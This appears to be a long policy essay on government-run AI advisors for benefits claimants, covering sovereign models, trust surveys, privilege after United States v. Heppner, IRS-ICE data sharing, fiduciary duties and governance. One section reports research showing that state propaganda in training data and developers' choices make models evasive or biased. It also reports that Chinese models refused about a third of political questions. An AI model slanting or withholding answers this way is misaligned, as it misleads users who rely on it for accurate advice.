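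EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing for this and other models at more than 10 million chip-hours on the public Alps supercomputer. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, that would be worth $20 million to $30 million, excluding salaries. A small country can afford this but can't match what the largest companies spend.

The researchers report that Apertus did better than other fully open models on multilingual tests, but heise online's *Apertus tested* concluded that the first version could not compete with the leading models. That version could handle only about 65,000 tokens at a time, too few for a 150-page medical file of perhaps 100,000, and it could not read a photograph of a refusal letter. Its training data ended in spring 2024, according to an interview published by the IT company ti&m, so it would need current documents to answer questions about new rules.

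Version 1.5 of Apertus, released on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026), accepts images and longer documents and can reason before answering (Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*). Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded four million times and is narrowing the gap with competing models, but that weaknesses on important tasks still make it hard for it to compete. Downloads don't show how many people use it, or for what. One known use is in the canton of Ticino, where a version trained further for translation is used in-house (Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*). This is useful public work, and it carries much less risk than advising someone whose income depends on the answer.

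Spain's government had the Barcelona Supercomputing Center train a family of models called ALIA, and named a tax agency chatbot among its first planned uses. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch but built later ones on open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Building on open-weight models looks more practical for an advisor, because the public money goes to local languages and rules while a company pays for the general training.

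A public developer also has to decide how its model should treat controversial subjects. The Apertus team wrote and published a Swiss AI Charter for this. Readers may disagree with the charter, but they can compare it with the model's answers.

### How states already shape models

A state can influence a model without training it. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of text from China's state-controlled media in an open training dataset, and found that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from that text. When they trained an open-weight model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This experiment is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the text itself can change the answers. Commercial models also described China's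 government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Governments that have no interest in propaganda also publish a great deal of text, and models learn benefit rules partly from official websites. If an agency's pages cover applications at length but appeals only briefly, a commercial chatbot may have learned the same emphasis. The man with the bad back would then get a second opinion from ChatGPT that is less independent of the government than he might expect. Nobody has tested this for benefits, but researchers could do so by training a small model with and without an agency's pages.

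Since August 2023, China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They were more restrictive even in English, which suggests that their developers' choices contributed to the restrictions, along with training data from the censored Chinese internet.

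Downloading a model doesn't remove this influence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines in 2025 and reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The center had a political interest in that result, but Pan and Xu's findings are consistent with it. Further training can undo some of this influence. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts, many on subjects that China censors, and reported that the model then answered them.

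This complicates the choice between Kimi and Ergo. Censorship of Chinese politics would rarely affect an answer about disability benefits, and these studies tested older models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A public body that chose Ergo to avoid the problem would give up about three months of progress and would still have to examine how Amazon had trained it. In any country, a government can make a private company's model evasive on chosen subjects, and the model can stay evasive when somebody else runs it.

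In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

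The order is evidence of what the government wants, but it doesn't show that the models' answers have changed. Part of it could help users, because a ban on hidden judgments would also forbid some kinds of secret steering. But the government that buys the model also decides what counts as neutral. The order covers only the models that agencies buy, though a company might prefer to train one model that meets the order's requirements and can also be sold to the public.

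Even sincere neutrality would be the wrong standard for advising the man with the bad back. The state pays public defenders to take their clients' side, and a public advisor should likewise take his side against the official who refused him, although an agency could argue that a neutral advisor should not.

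## Surveys of trust, and confidentiality from the state

Philadelphia's public defenders spared many of their clients life in prison, but good results don't guarantee trust. Around 1970, a researcher asked one defendant whether he'd had a lawyer in court, and the defendant replied, "No, I had a public defender."

Casper later ran a much larger study. *Criminal Courts* (Casper, 1976) reports interviews with 812 men facing felony charges in Phoenix, Baltimore and Detroit. Interviewers spoke to 628 of them again after their cases ended.

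| | Private lawyers | Public defenders |
|---|---|---|
| "Most are on their client's side" (start of the case) | 86% | 36% |
| "Most fight hard for their clients" (start of the case) | 87% | 42% |
| "My lawyer was on my side" (after the case) | 81% | 58% |
| "My lawyer fought hard for me" (after the case) | 75% | 56% |
| Talked with the lawyer for more than three hours | Nearly half | 14% |

At the start, 49 percent of the men thought most public defenders were on the state's side. Their high opinion of private lawyers can't have come mainly from experience, because 61 percent had never hired one. Nearly half of those who preferred private lawyers said the reason was money, because a lawyer works harder for whoever is paying. One man in Phoenix gave his public defender a perfect score after the judge dismissed the charge, but said that next time he would try to hire a private lawyer, who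 "would fight harder".

Public defenders' clients were less satisfied than the other lawyers' clients, but they got similar sentences and pleaded guilty about as often, so results don't explain the difference. The time they spent with their lawyers explains much more of it. Nearly 60 percent of public defenders' clients had talked with their lawyer for less than half an hour, and the difference in satisfaction shrank sharply when Casper compared clients who had spent similar amounts of time with their lawyers. But extra time with a lawyer was not associated with a better result. An AI advisor can talk for hours at little cost, so it could win people's trust without giving them better advice.

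Clients who went to trial were also more satisfied, whatever sentence they got. Philadelphia's defenders might therefore have scored badly on client satisfaction, because many of their clients pleaded guilty.

These interviews are 50 years old and included only men, but later research also found mistrust. Clair (2020) found that many of the poor and working-class defendants in the study mistrusted their lawyers and tried to learn the law themselves, contrary to the common assumption that such defendants passively accept what their lawyers do. Hussemann's research at the University of Minnesota found that defendants didn't expect outstanding work from a public defender and judged the court mainly by the outcome of their case.

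### Whom people trust with AI

In the 1976 study, men who distrusted government institutions in general also tended to distrust public defenders. A public AI advisor would probably meet the same distrust, and surveys give some idea of how much there would be in different countries. But these surveys mostly measure whether people trust their government to regulate AI, which is not the same as trusting it to run an advisor.

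Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of about 23,000 adults in 30 countries. On average, 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The table gives the figures for countries with public AI projects.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI | Public AI project |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | America.gov |
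| Great Britain | 39% | GOV.UK Chat |
| Canada | 40% | Charlie, the tax chatbot |
| South Korea | 46% | AI for Everyone |
| Switzerland | 55% | Apertus |
| Malaysia | 73% | MyGOV |
| Singapore | 81% | A chatbot in testing |

Ipsos ran its survey in spring 2025, before several of these projects launched, so the answers reflect opinions of governments more than of chatbots. High trust also doesn't mean the service is good, as Malaysia's error-prone chatbot shows.

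Companies did no better in the same survey, where 48 percent of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Americans who distrust a government chatbot won't necessarily trust ChatGPT more.

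Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Another Pew survey from spring 2025 found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 31 percent in the Ipsos survey. Almost as many Americans, 43 percent, trusted the European Union to do it (Pew Research Center, 2025). In nearly all of the 25 countries surveyed, people who liked the EU were more likely to trust it on AI.

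Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI, which Gottfried and colleagues describe as a shift. If trust depends on who is in power, a public advisor could lose many of its users' confidence after an election even if its answers stayed the same.

### Distrust doesn't always stop people

Americans are using chatbots more despite their distrust. The share who use them rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question slightly. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 62 to 67 percent. One in five adults now gets medical advice from a chatbot, although 71 percent expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but adults under 50 are twice as likely as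 older adults to use ChatGPT.

Comparisons between countries suggest a closer connection. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, also included in Stanford HAI's report, found high trust and heavy use of AI at work in India, China and Nigeria, and less of both in most of Europe and North America. But the survey was online, and its respondents in Nigeria were unusually urban and well educated. Trust might lead people to use AI, or people might come to trust a tool that their job already requires.

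Trust seems to matter more when an AI acts for someone than when it only gives advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 people three AI advisors' answers to everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which advisor they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult and 38 percent of choices about letting an AI act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the result suggests that South Korea's benefits agent will need more trust than a chatbot that only answers questions.

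When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants in the experiment most often picked the advisor that reasoned from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite decision. This result is also encouraging for advisors that have to give unwelcome news.

Many people go without free help for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Complex Decisions Under Short Time Constraints*, published by NACDL, an association of US defence lawyers, cites estimates that millions of people facing minor charges go through court without a lawyer even though the law entitles them to one. In related research, NACDL lists possible reasons, including extra fees, the wait for a court to appoint a lawyer and the belief that the charge isn't serious. Inconvenience also kept people away from Pension Wise. A public advisor that people can reach in seconds might attract many users who say they distrust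 it.

### What users might hide

People who use an advisor they distrust may still leave things out. Suppose the man with the bad back works at his cousin's garage on Saturdays for cash. The earnings could reduce his benefit, and the Social Security Administration might treat the work as evidence that he can hold a job. A good advisor needs to know about it. Other users might have to mention an unfiled tax return, an expired visa or something they did that may have been a crime.

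If mentioning the garage would make the advice worth $600 more on average, but would cost him $12,000 (about a year of benefit) if the agency found out, he is better off keeping quiet whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is above 5 percent. This is true even if officials would never look, because his decision depends on what he believes they might do. The advisor would then give him a confident answer based on the wrong facts, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the error.

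If a claimant with undeclared earnings is afraid to ask about them, an advisor can't tell him that he has to report the work, or how to do it with the least damage to his claim. The law accepts this argument for confidentiality between lawyers and their clients. It also answers the objection that the state has every right to know about the earnings and shouldn't pay for an advisor that keeps them secret.

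### Lawyer-client privilege and chatbots

Lawyer-client privilege generally prevents courts and opponents from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they said to each other. It covers communications made for the purpose of legal advice that they intend to keep confidential, and do keep confidential. A public defender's clients have the same privilege as people who pay for their own lawyers, even though the state pays the defender. The privilege doesn't cover a request for help with a future crime or fraud, so the man could safely ask a legal aid lawyer about the work he did last Saturday, but not about how to hide the work he plans to do next Saturday.

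In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that a defendant's conversations with an AI were not privileged. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner learned that he was a target and, without his lawyers suggesting it, used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these conversations.

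Rakoff gave three reasons why the conversations weren't privileged:

1. Claude is not a lawyer.
2. Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, including government regulators.
3. Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude in the sense the law requires, since he acted without his lawyers' direction and Claude says it can't give formal legal advice.

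The judge thought the third point was harder to decide than the others. Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. A lawyer's advice can also lose its protection if the client types it into a chatbot.

The same reasoning would cause trouble for a public advisor in the United States. A government chatbot isn't a lawyer either, and its users' claim to privilege would be even weaker if it declined to give advice, as GOV.UK Chat does. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that the ruling threatens the legal help people can get from AI. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose privilege too.

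The decision doesn't bind other courts. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts it with a Michigan ruling from the same year that protected the ChatGPT material of a person without a lawyer. That ruling relied on the work-product rule, which is separate from privilege and protects what people prepare for a lawsuit. The man with the bad back, who also has no lawyer, might benefit more from this rule than from privilege. But people can lose its protection by showing the material to their opponent, and a court might decide that typing it into the benefits agency's own chatbot counts as doing so.

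Rakoff's remark about agents suggests a safer arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and use them under lawyers' supervision. A legal aid office could do the same for its clients, though no court has settled how much supervision would be enough.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

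An official promise of confidentiality can fail even when a strict law backs it. After Watergate exposed abuses of tax records, Congress barred the IRS from sharing those records with other agencies except under narrow conditions. Wrongful disclosure can lead to fines and prison, according to the think tank Brookings.

The IRS had encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax, and issued identification numbers to people who couldn't get a Social Security number. Brookings notes that people with these numbers had been assured their data would stay private. That promise was valuable to the government as well as to the immigrants. In 2022, about 3.8 million returns included at least one such number, and those returns reported about $21 billion in income, Social Security and Medicare taxes.

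In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of that department, then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289 (Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026)). The law requires an agency requesting data to provide the taxpayer's name and address, so that it can't use tax records to find people at will. But the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field if the name and identification number matched. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The law also limits disclosure to officials working "personally and directly" on a criminal investigation or court case, yet one ICE employee received all the results.

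A federal judge halted the IRS's sharing of taxpayer information with ICE in November 2025 and later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times (Fortune, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE*, 2026). A second judge barred ICE from using the addresses. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the first judge's order, objecting that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records "without any individual review" (Raymond, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, 2026).

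The courts therefore enforced the law, but only after ICE had the addresses. The appeals court said that unlawful disclosures would probably be difficult or impossible to remedy, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). ICE has said it did not use the addresses to deport people. In February the same court had refused to block the agreement itself, because the statute allows the IRS to hand over addresses in response to a proper request. The challenge to the second judge's order went to another appeals court, whose judges suggested in October that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

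Some immigrants have stopped filing tax returns. María José Solís, who runs a tax firm in Maryland, said more than 550 of her regular clients, about 15 percent, had disappeared this year (AllSides' *Drop in immigrant tax filings may cost government billions* (2026)). Not all of them stayed away out of fear. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some had been deported and others had left the area or the country, but that a larger number had decided not to file. One firm's losses can't show what happened nationally, but they suggest that people respond when a government breaks a promise about their data.

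### Records that government chatbots collect

A conversation with a public advisor could reveal far more about a person than an address does, yet have weaker legal protection than a tax return. The Privacy Act of 1974, the main US law on agencies' records, covers only citizens and permanent residents, and only records that officials look up by a name or other identifier. It also lets agencies share records for any announced "routine use" that fits the purpose for which they collected the information.

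People can use America.gov without an account, but a refusal letter that someone uploads will usually have a name on it. The site is eventually meant to handle Medicare, Social Security and passports, and it will have to identify its users if it files applications for them. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* says handling these services will require much more trust.

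Checking an advisor's quality can also conflict with confidentiality, because somebody has to read the conversations. GOV.UK Chat's reviewers, some of them from other departments, don't need names, but a detailed account of a refused claim could identify the claimant to an official who had worked on it. GDS tells new users of the app how it uses their conversations, but few people facing a deadline read such notices closely.

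### Conversations that companies hold

Companies that run commercial chatbots also keep records. The privacy policy in *Heppner* let Anthropic disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a court order. In January 2026 another federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations suing it. Rakoff cites that decision for the view that users don't have substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily share with a company that keeps them in the normal course of business.

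If the man uses a commercial advisor, the agency that refused him at least has no direct access to his conversations. Officials would have to suspect that he had told ChatGPT something useful and then get it from OpenAI, which could resist in court. But the company can't protect copies on his own phone or computer, and the FBI found Heppner's conversations in his home.

| Whom he tells about the garage | Does US privilege apply? | How the benefits agency could find out |
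|---|---|---|
| A legal aid lawyer | Yes, for advice about past work | Usually only if he agrees |
| A chatbot his lawyer told him to use | Possibly | By persuading a court that privilege doesn't apply |
| A commercial chatbot | Not under *Heppner* | From the company or from his own devices |
| The agency's own chatbot | Probably not | From its own records, unless a legal or technical barrier stops it |

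For this kind of question, a commercial chatbot is probably safer than one run by the agency, and a legal aid lawyer is safer than either. A public advisor could be safer than the commercial one if the law stopped the agencies its users are dealing with from seeing its records. Without that protection, the public advisor should warn him, before he mentions the garage, that the agency could see what he says.

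## How a public AI advisor could be governed

The Taxpayer Advocate Service is part of the IRS, but its job is to help people in disputes with the IRS. Anyone designing a public AI advisor faces many of the choices Congress faced with that office: whom it serves, who can dismiss its head, where its money comes from, what it may discuss, who sees its records, and who pays when it is wrong. Because the advisor is software, its designers must also decide what the supplier may change and when a person should take over.

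### Whose interests the advisor serves

A law could require the advisor to give everyone correct information, or to take the user's side. Germany places the first duty on the bodies that handle benefits, which must advise anyone who asks about their rights. According to *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the advice must be correct, clear and complete, and a leaflet alone is usually not enough. Officials handling a claim must also volunteer advice when an option is so plainly useful that any sensible person would take it. They don't have to find the best possible result for each claimant, so the duty falls short of taking the claimant's side.

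Lawyers and trustees owe more than this. They are fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies offering AI assistants should count as fiduciaries too. These companies control the assistants' training, memory and updates, which users come to rely on but can't check. For Lange, a developer becomes a fiduciary because it has undertaken to act for the user, by building an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side. Control and reliance alone aren't enough, since an employer also has power over employees without being their fiduciary. Lange derives four duties from fiduciary status.

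| Duty | What it asks of a developer | What it could mean for a public advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep the company's interests from shaping the system at users' expense | Keep the benefits budget out of decisions about answers |
| Care | Look for harm that users can't see for themselves | Find out what happened to people after they took the advice |
| Good faith | Revise the system only for purposes that users signed up for | Don't discourage appeals because a minister dislikes them |
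| Candour | Announce important changes in advance, with reasons | Do the same, and tell users what the advisor can't discuss |

Under the duty of loyalty, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business is in breach even if the business does well. A developer under this duty must remove the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the team that watches revenue from the team that trains the model. If that fails, it must give up the activity that creates the conflict. The duty would make vague advice easier to regulate, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove that any answer was false. It would only have to show that the people choosing between two versions of a chatbot had looked at which one earned more from advertising.

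Lange is writing about commercial assistants that people use for weeks or months. The man with the bad back might ask only one question, so Erickson's argument in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) covers his case more easily. Erickson bases the duty on how a chatbot behaves, so a company that designs one to act like a trusted advisor should accept an advisor's obligations. It should disclose a conflict, remove it or decline to answer. The experiments with labelled book recommendations suggest that disclosure is the weakest of these options.

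Erickson also answers three objections. The first is that a chatbot is only a tool, but Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies that build and run it. The second is that the standard is unworkable, but law firms and clinics already meet one like it. The third is that a loyal advisor would be a nanny, and Erickson replies that it could warn an adult about vaping and still supply the information. Erickson admits that the line between warning and refusing would still have to be drawn case by case.

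State legislators have begun to consider requiring chatbot providers to be loyal to users. Early in 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states. One introduced later, North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. An earlier North Carolina bill with a similar duty was still in committee in March, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026), and North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) would also add such a duty. But Senate Bill 963 exempts government bodies that provide chatbots for official purposes, so a state benefits agency would not owe its chatbot's users the loyalty that a claims company would.

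### Whether a duty on companies would be enough

If the law made every commercial advisor loyal to its users, a government might not need its own advisor. Existing law may already require some of this loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a platform that secretly instructs its AI agent to favour certain sellers violates the duty of loyalty under ordinary agency law.

The best evidence on what such a duty achieves comes from finance. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares American states where courts hold financial advisors to a fiduciary duty with states where they don't. The duty raised the risk-adjusted returns on deferred annuities by a quarter of a percentage point, or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000. It also cut the entry of affected firms by 16 percent. The paper's simulations suggest that a stricter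 duty would keep improving the advice. The advice had much room to improve, since Egan and colleagues found that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

So a duty of loyalty can work, at least for products whose fees and returns a court can look up. A court would find it harder to tell whether a chatbot had given someone weak help with an appeal. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, also fear that treating online platforms as fiduciaries would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) replies that such critics misread corporate law when they say the duty would conflict with what directors owe shareholders. That may be right, but it doesn't answer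 the worry about complacency. Lange concedes the point by offering the duty as a complement to regulation rather than a substitute.

The duty also doesn't improve access. A court can punish a company for steering the man towards a sponsor, but it can't easily make the company give him its best model for free, read his 150-page file or pay for a person to take over. If the duty raises costs, as it seems to have done for annuities, fewer companies may offer free advice.

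A commercial advisor under a strict duty of loyalty might well be more loyal to its users than a public one that answered to the benefits agency. Imposing that duty on companies would therefore weaken the argument for public provision based on advertising, but not the arguments based on access and human help. A legislature that wanted both kinds of advisor could impose the same duty on both, which would mean deleting North Carolina's exemption.

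### Appointing the head

A minister who appoints the head can replace a head who fails, as Oregon's governor did, but also one who is inconvenient. A commission appointed by several bodies, like New Mexico's, protects the head better but makes a bad one harder to remove.

For the US federal government, the second option became doubtful on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026)). It upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A service that only gives advice makes no rules and decides no claims, so its lawyers could argue that it exercises no executive power, but nobody has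 tested that argument. A non-profit outside the government, modelled on the Legal Services Corporation, looks safer, and states can still set up their own commissions.

The National Taxpayer Advocate has less protection than the title suggests. The Treasury Secretary appoints the Advocate, who reports to the head of the IRS (U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7803* (2014)). But the statute has one rule worth copying, which removes the incentive to go easy on the IRS in the hope of promotion. The Advocate must not have worked for the IRS in the previous two years, except in the Advocate's own office, and must agree not to work there for five years afterwards.

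The staff need independence as well as the head. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) reports that no law specifically lets the Advocate hire lawyers, and under the IRS manual the Advocate's staff must go to the IRS's own lawyers for some legal advice. An AI advisor would have the same weakness if its engineers worked for the benefits agency, because its head would depend on them to learn the system's instructions.

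A panel of users is cheaper than a commission but easier to ignore. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel (2026), a group of citizens who suggested improvements to the IRS, announced a "temporary administrative suspension" from 13 February 2026 and stopped accepting new issues.

### Money over several years

Annual budgets let a legislature stop paying for a bad service, but they also let it threaten a good service's funding every year. Promising the money in advance helps only until the legislature takes it back, as happened to American public broadcasters. A levy on an industry works when that industry is the user's likely opponent, as with Pension Wise, but not in benefits disputes, where the opponent is the state.

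A formula could protect the budget better. For example, the benefits agency might have to pay the advisor £10 for every claim the agency refused. That would cover nearly eight questions per refused claimant at the earlier estimate of £1.27 per question, which allows for referring 5 percent of questions to a person. Funding would rise with the demand for advice, and the agency would have a small incentive to get its decisions right the first time.

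The charge should apply to refusals, not appeals. If the advisor earned £10 for every appeal, it would gain by encouraging hopeless ones, and the agency would save £10 whenever it talked somebody out of appealing. Even with a charge on refusals, the agency might leave claims undecided or press people to withdraw them, so someone would have to watch for both. A legislature could also repeal the formula, though it would have to do so openly.

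### Subjects and claims against the government

The narrowest public advisor would only restate official guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does. A wider one would advise people on their own cases, including whether to appeal. The widest would also tell them when a court might find a government rule unlawful. Each step would help more people but make mistakes more serious. It would also make political retaliation more likely. The US Congress, for example, restricted legal aid lawyers after they had won cases against the government.

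A reasonable compromise is for the advisor to cover individual appeals and refer questions about whether a rule is lawful to legal aid. It could still give those users a starting point. In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work, recommends that automated tools tell users when the law is unsettled and, where practicable, provide the underlying statutes, rules and court decisions.

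The legislature should set the limits on the advisor's scope in a public rule, so that an operator can't narrow it by editing its instructions. The advisor should say when a question is outside those limits and name someone who can answer it.

### Who holds the records

The Taxpayer Advocate partly solves the problem of the man's Saturday job. Under the IRS's *Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) Confidentiality* (2025), a chapter of the agency's manual, each local advocate may decline to tell the IRS what a taxpayer has said, or even that the taxpayer has been in touch. The advocates' offices must have their own phone, fax, electronic communications and postal address. A senator who sponsored the law said he wanted to "build some walls" between them and the rest of the IRS.

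Those protections have exceptions. Staff may not conceal a felony, and they must report fraud to the National Taxpayer Advocate if the taxpayer won't help correct it. The Advocate then decides whether to tell the IRS, and the taxpayer has no right to insist on silence. If a benefits advisor followed the same rules, the man could ask how to report his earnings without the agency automatically learning of them, but the agency might be told if he then refused to report them.

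The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted by three advocacy groups, shows why rules for companies don't transfer easily to public advisors. It would stop companies from using chat logs to target advertising, let users download their logs, and generally require companies to delete them within five years. A government body could compel access only with a wiretap warrant. But a benefits agency that ran its own chatbot would already have the logs and wouldn't need to compel anyone. The bill also forbids chatbot providers to suggest that conversations are confidential. That is sensible for a company whose logs a court can demand, but an advisor with real legal protection would need an exemption to tell users about that protection.

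A separate body should therefore hold the records in its own database, with its own encryption keys, and be legally barred from sharing the records with the benefits agency. Deleting the records immediately would be safer for users, but it would make it impossible to find out whether the advice had helped them.

### What suppliers may change, and when a person takes over

A public body that rents a model could accept every update or insist on a fixed version for a set period. It could also use an open-weight model instead, so that no supplier could impose updates. Automatic updates keep the service current but can suddenly change the advice. Fixing the version means running an older model for a few weeks, but it lets the public body compare the old and new models on the same questions before switching, which seems worth the delay for advice on appeals.

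Lange argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The supplier would answer for what it trains the model to do, and the public body for the instructions and documents it provides. The contract should require advance notice of changes, reasons for them and time to move, which Lange thinks developers also owe their users.

The public body also has to decide what triggers a referral to a person. Leaving the decision to the model costs little, but the operator saves money each time the model doesn't refer someone. Letting users choose is fairer to them, though ACUS goes further and wants a tool to put people in touch with a human whenever it can't answer or they are struggling to use it. Fixed triggers would make it harder for the operator to cut referrals unnoticed. They could include a deadline within a week, and any conversation in which the advisor is about to say that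 a claim isn't worth pursuing.

Advice against appealing deserves the extra check because a person who follows it will drop the case, and nobody else will review it. If the advisor wrongly encourages an appeal, an official or a judge will still look at the case. If 3 percent of questions led to advice against appealing, a £25 referral for each would add 75 pence to the average cost of a question.

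### Who pays for wrong advice

In the United States, the person who follows wrong official advice usually bears the loss. A man named Richmond, who received a federal disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him wrong information, orally and in writing. He earned too much and lost six months of benefits. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government can't pay benefits that the law doesn't authorise, even when its employee's mistake led to the loss.

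Congress can make exceptions. Social Security may accept a late appeal if its own action misled the claimant, and it can backdate an application if the person didn't apply earlier because an employee misinformed them. It is unclear whether a wrong answer from America.gov would count under either rule.

Unlike a government, a company may have to stand by what its chatbot says. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German court in Hamm held a cosmetic-treatment company's directors responsible when its chatbot wrongly described them as specialists. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but gave permission to appeal. A 2024 Canadian decision was similar, and California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

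Germany treats claimants much better. If a benefits body gives wrong advice, or fails to give advice it owed, and the person loses a benefit as a result, the body must put them in the position they would have been in with proper advice. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but loses the remedy if their own gross negligence or deliberate conduct contributed to the loss. A separate claim for damages does require intent or negligence, and it depends on a natural person having carried out the public task (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). That requirement would be awkward to apply to a chatbot. The no-fault remedy fits a chatbot well, because a court need only ask whether the advice was wrong and what the claimant lost as a result.

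No-fault liability gives an agency a reason to make its chatbot say less. Germany's rule limits this incentive by covering missing advice as well as wrong advice. The rule also costs the state less than it might seem, since the state mostly pays what it would have owed anyway.

Any such remedy needs proof of what the advisor said. ACUS recommends giving users a dated written record of the conversation. It notes that agencies generally tell people they can't rely on automated guidance, and asks agencies to consider accepting honest reliance as a defence against penalties. This defence would protect someone who filled in a form wrongly on a chatbot's advice, but it wouldn't have helped Richmond, who lost a benefit and paid no penalty.

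### Paying independent providers instead

A government could pay others to run advisors, through either grants to charities or vouchers that users spend where they like. In both cases, a government agency would not control the advisors' instructions. Several providers would also make different mistakes, as long as they didn't all use the same model.

Vouchers have the same problem as flat fees, because providers keep more money when they refer fewer users to a person. A £20 voucher would cover about 16 questions at £1.27 each. A provider that never made referrals would spend about 32 pence on the model's answers and could keep most of the rest. Users couldn't easily tell that it was doing this, so competition would reward friendly answers more than careful ones. The government could pay for referrals separately, but it would then have to check whether each was necessary.

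Grants to charities suit advice better, because charities have their own reasons to care about the people they serve. A public body could supply a tested model and money for referrals, and each charity could write its own instructions for the model. The drawbacks are uneven coverage and some duplicated work. Because charities can choose their clients, the grants would probably work best alongside a basic public service that accepts everyone.

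### Safeguards that only software allows

Four safeguards are available for software that nobody could apply to a lawyer, and some organisations already use them.

| Safeguard | What outsiders could learn | What they would miss | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Whether the operator tells the model to discourage appeals | Habits from training, and gaps in the documents | Anthropic and xAI, for their consumer chatbots |
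| A public log of changed answers | When the advice on a subject changed, and why | Changes in answers that nobody tests | None of the government chatbots described earlier is known to |
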